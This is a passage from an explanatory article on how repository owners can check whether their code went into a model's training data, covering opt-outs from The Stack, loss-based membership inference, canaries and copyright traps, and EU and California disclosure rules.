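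The original file was always in the collection, so the test doesn't show how often the search would suggest a convincing but wrong source for code that was never there. The collection was also tiny compared with a real corpus. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search over trillions of tokens that allows for substituted, inserted and deleted words, but such searches still depend on similar wording.

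### Duplicates with different wording

Developers often search their training data for benchmark questions and remove any matches. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which such searches miss. They checked two sets of programming problems against 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data and all of its fine-tuning data. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, as the tool above does. They then selected the 100 closest training texts for each problem and asked a version of Gemini 3 Flash whether each text had equivalent content.

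A search for semantic duplicates found at least one for 77.5 per cent of the 468 CodeForces problems and for all 257 problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The search had to be extensive, because considering only the closest match for each CodeForces problem lowered the share to 28.4 per cent.

Some of these duplicates may be only partial, because the label also applied to texts that covered just part of a problem or went beyond it. MBPP problems are also so simple that many people would write equivalent code independently.

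The study shows that a corpus may still contain the logic of a repository owner's code, written differently, when a text search finds no match. But finding the same logic wouldn't show that anyone had copied the owner's file, so a search based on meaning is useful for finding candidates but provides weaker evidence of origin than a long textual match.

### What an opt-out changes

Owners who find their code in The Stack can ask BigCode to remove it by filing a request on GitHub. BigCode checks that the person owns the repositories, leaves them out of the next version, and keeps the request on file so that later versions exclude them too. People who download the dataset must agree to use the latest version.

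*SantaCoder* (2023), a paper about an early BigCode model, reports that the first round had nine requests, covering 299 repositories, by the end of October 2022. The dataset had already excluded 161 of these repositories because of their licences, and BigCode removed the other 138.

An opt-out does not change a model that has already been trained. Removing a repository now would have no effect on StarCoder2, which was trained on version 2.0.1. To remove the files' influence completely, the developer would have to retrain the model without them.

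An opt-out also covers only the repository, so copies of its files in other projects stay. If the removed file was the one chosen from its near-duplicate cluster, another copy could take its place the next time Hugging Face selects files for the training set.

When a project has many contributors, it can be unclear who may opt its code out of training. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a discussion on the forum of the NixOS software project, a contributor objects to the use of the project's repositories but has no authority to remove them. Another contributor welcomes training because it could make models better at Nix, the project's programming language. Someone else sees little point in opting out after companies have already used the data, but the first contributor replies that opting out might still keep the code out of future models.

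### Membership inference from loss

Without the corpus, the owner has to test the model itself. The simplest form of membership inference uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a file x with n tokens, it is:

L(x) = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the token probabilities used earlier to measure extraction. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so the test classifies a file as a member if L(x) is below a chosen threshold.

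Simple text has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it, so a low loss alone doesn't show that a text was in the training data. One remedy is to subtract another model's loss on the same text, as a measure of how predictable the text is in general. Another, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, since a text the model wasn't trained on is likely to contain a few very improbable ones.

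The Hubble experiment, in which a score of 50 per cent is guessing, shows how weak the signal is. If the results for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, the scores reported earlier translate into the share of members that a test could identify at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Hubble score | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | about 1.4% |
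| 16 | 73% | about 7% |
| 64 | 99.6% | about 92% |

The test would therefore flag a file that appeared once in the training data only slightly more often than a file that never appeared. More elaborate methods help somewhat. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many comparison models to learn what scores to expect when a text was in the training data and when it wasn't. The equivalent score still stayed below 70 per cent in realistic settings.

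Large models see most texts only once or a few times among trillions of tokens, so a single file has little effect on the weights. Membership is also hard to define, because a new function may share most of its lines with older code and so have a low loss even though the exact file was never in the corpus. Liu and colleagues, who ran the deletion experiments described earlier, cite this as one reason membership inference has progressed slowly.

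There is evidence that many test sets for membership inference attacks are flawed because the members (texts the model was trained on) and non-members come from different periods. A classifier can then tell them apart by recognising dates or new terms. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this with simple classifiers that did not use the model, yet did better than the published attacks on the datasets examined. Good results on such datasets are therefore no evidence that an attack can detect whether a model was trained on a text.

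### Detectors built for code

Some detectors use features specific to code. *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) describes a method that hides names, comments and fixed text in a program and asks the model to fill them in. A model is unlikely to guess an unusual comment, so a correct answer suggests that the file was in its training data. The method detected about 84 per cent of the training files tested, compared with 48 per cent for a conventional clone detector.

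Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who also studied CodeParrot, trained a classifier to tell from a code model's outputs whether a given piece of code was in the model's training data. *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* reports that the classifier identified 95 per cent of the code that was in the training data, but also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the code that was not. That false-positive rate is far too high to support an accusation that a model was trained on someone's code.

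Both studies tested models that are small by current standards, so their results may not carry over to a model trained on trillions of tokens. File-level detectors also have trouble with near-copies, since a model may fill in a comment correctly because it learned the comment from a similar file in another repository.

### Testing a whole repository

A weak signal can become useful when it is measured across many files. Suppose an owner pairs each published file with a similar unpublished one, and the model assigns a higher probability to the published file in 54 per cent of pairs. With 100 pairs, this could easily be luck, but with 1,000 pairs, chance alone would produce a result at least this high only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

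This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but files in one repository often share code. It also requires unpublished files that match the published ones in age, style and purpose, and few owners have hundreds of those. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combined several membership tests in a similar way. It correctly distinguished training data from held-out data for parts of The Pile, with no false positives, but it used held-out data that matched the training data well.

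Alternatively, data tables can be tested without unpublished data. If the rows are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the table should not favour the published order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability of the published order with the probabilities of many shuffled versions. This requires access to the model's token probabilities. The test worked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and on datasets of only 1,000 examples. It would not suit most 3D meshes, whose vertices are usually listed in an order that follows the object's shape, because a model could favour that order without having seen the file.

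### Canaries and copyright traps

Before publishing a file, its owner can add a canary, a unique random string that has no other reason to be in a corpus. Canaries also solve the problem of finding controls, because the owner can generate 1,000 strings by the same random process, publish one and keep the other 999 secret for comparison. If the model gives the published string the highest probability, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, by the same formula as in the matched comparison. The strings differ only in which one the owner published, so neither age nor style can explain the result.

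It is difficult to get a model to memorise the canary. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) hid made-up sentences, or "copyright traps", in books used to train CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* reports that traps repeated 100 times were not detectable. Long traps repeated 1,000 times were detectable, but the detection score was only 75 per cent. Larger models might need fewer copies.

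Repeating an identical trap makes it easier for deduplication to find. Varying each copy slightly may avoid this, since ten versions with small differences were nearly as effective as ten exact copies in the later *Mosaic Memory* experiments. Deduplication by file, as in The Stack, would also leave traps in place if the files containing them differed.

Other filters are harder to avoid. Hugging Face replaces names, email addresses, passwords and access keys in The Stack v3's training set with placeholders, and the software could easily mistake a random string for a key. A made-up sentence in a comment would be more likely to survive, but it would clutter the code, and other people might copy it into their own projects. Detecting the trap would then show that the model's developer had used some copy of the file, but not necessarily the owner's.

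### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, even if the weights are open. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the requirement.

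Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers must name the larger public datasets they used and describe other sources in general terms. For data they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10 per cent of web domains by the amount of content collected, with a lower requirement for small companies. They do not have to list individual works, so a developer that downloaded 100 million repositories could cover them with a single entry, "github.com".

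The EU's code of practice for these models, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Companies that sign its copyright chapter agree to adopt a copyright policy, respect machine-readable opt-outs when they crawl the web, reduce the risk of infringing outputs and provide a contact for complaints. The main opt-out it names is robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may collect from a website. This is little help to most programmers, because GitHub controls the robots.txt file for its site. They can ask the complaints contact whether a company used a particular file, but the code of practice doesn't oblige the company to tell them.

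California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover, among other things, the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, the collection period and whether the data includes copyrighted material.

Neither law requires anything close to the record that Hugging Face keeps for each file:

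| | EU summary | California summary | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | larger public datasets and main web domains | sources or owners of datasets | repository and file path |
| Version | period of collection | period of collection | exact commit |
| Licence | none for individual files | whether the developer bought or licensed the data | licences detected for each file |

The name of a public dataset may be the most useful part of an EU summary for a repository owner. If a developer names The Stack v3, the owner can look up the file, the commit and the detected licence. Finding the file there would show that it was available for training, but not that the model was trained on it, because the developer may have filtered the dataset further. If the developer crawled GitHub itself, the summary gives the owner nothing to search.

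| Method | What it can establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash lookup | an identical file is in the corpus | file list and hashes |
| Username lookup | a repository is on the dataset's list | public web page |
| Full-text search | an exact passage is in the corpus | searchable corpus |
| Similarity search | similar code is in the corpus | searchable corpus |
| Loss test on one file | very little, unless the corpus had many copies | token probabilities |
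| Test on many files | the developer probably used the collection or near-copies of it | token probabilities and matched unpublished files |
| Canary or trap | the developer used a file containing the planted text | preparation before the crawl, and usually token probabilities |
| Legal disclosure | the general sources of the data | published summary |
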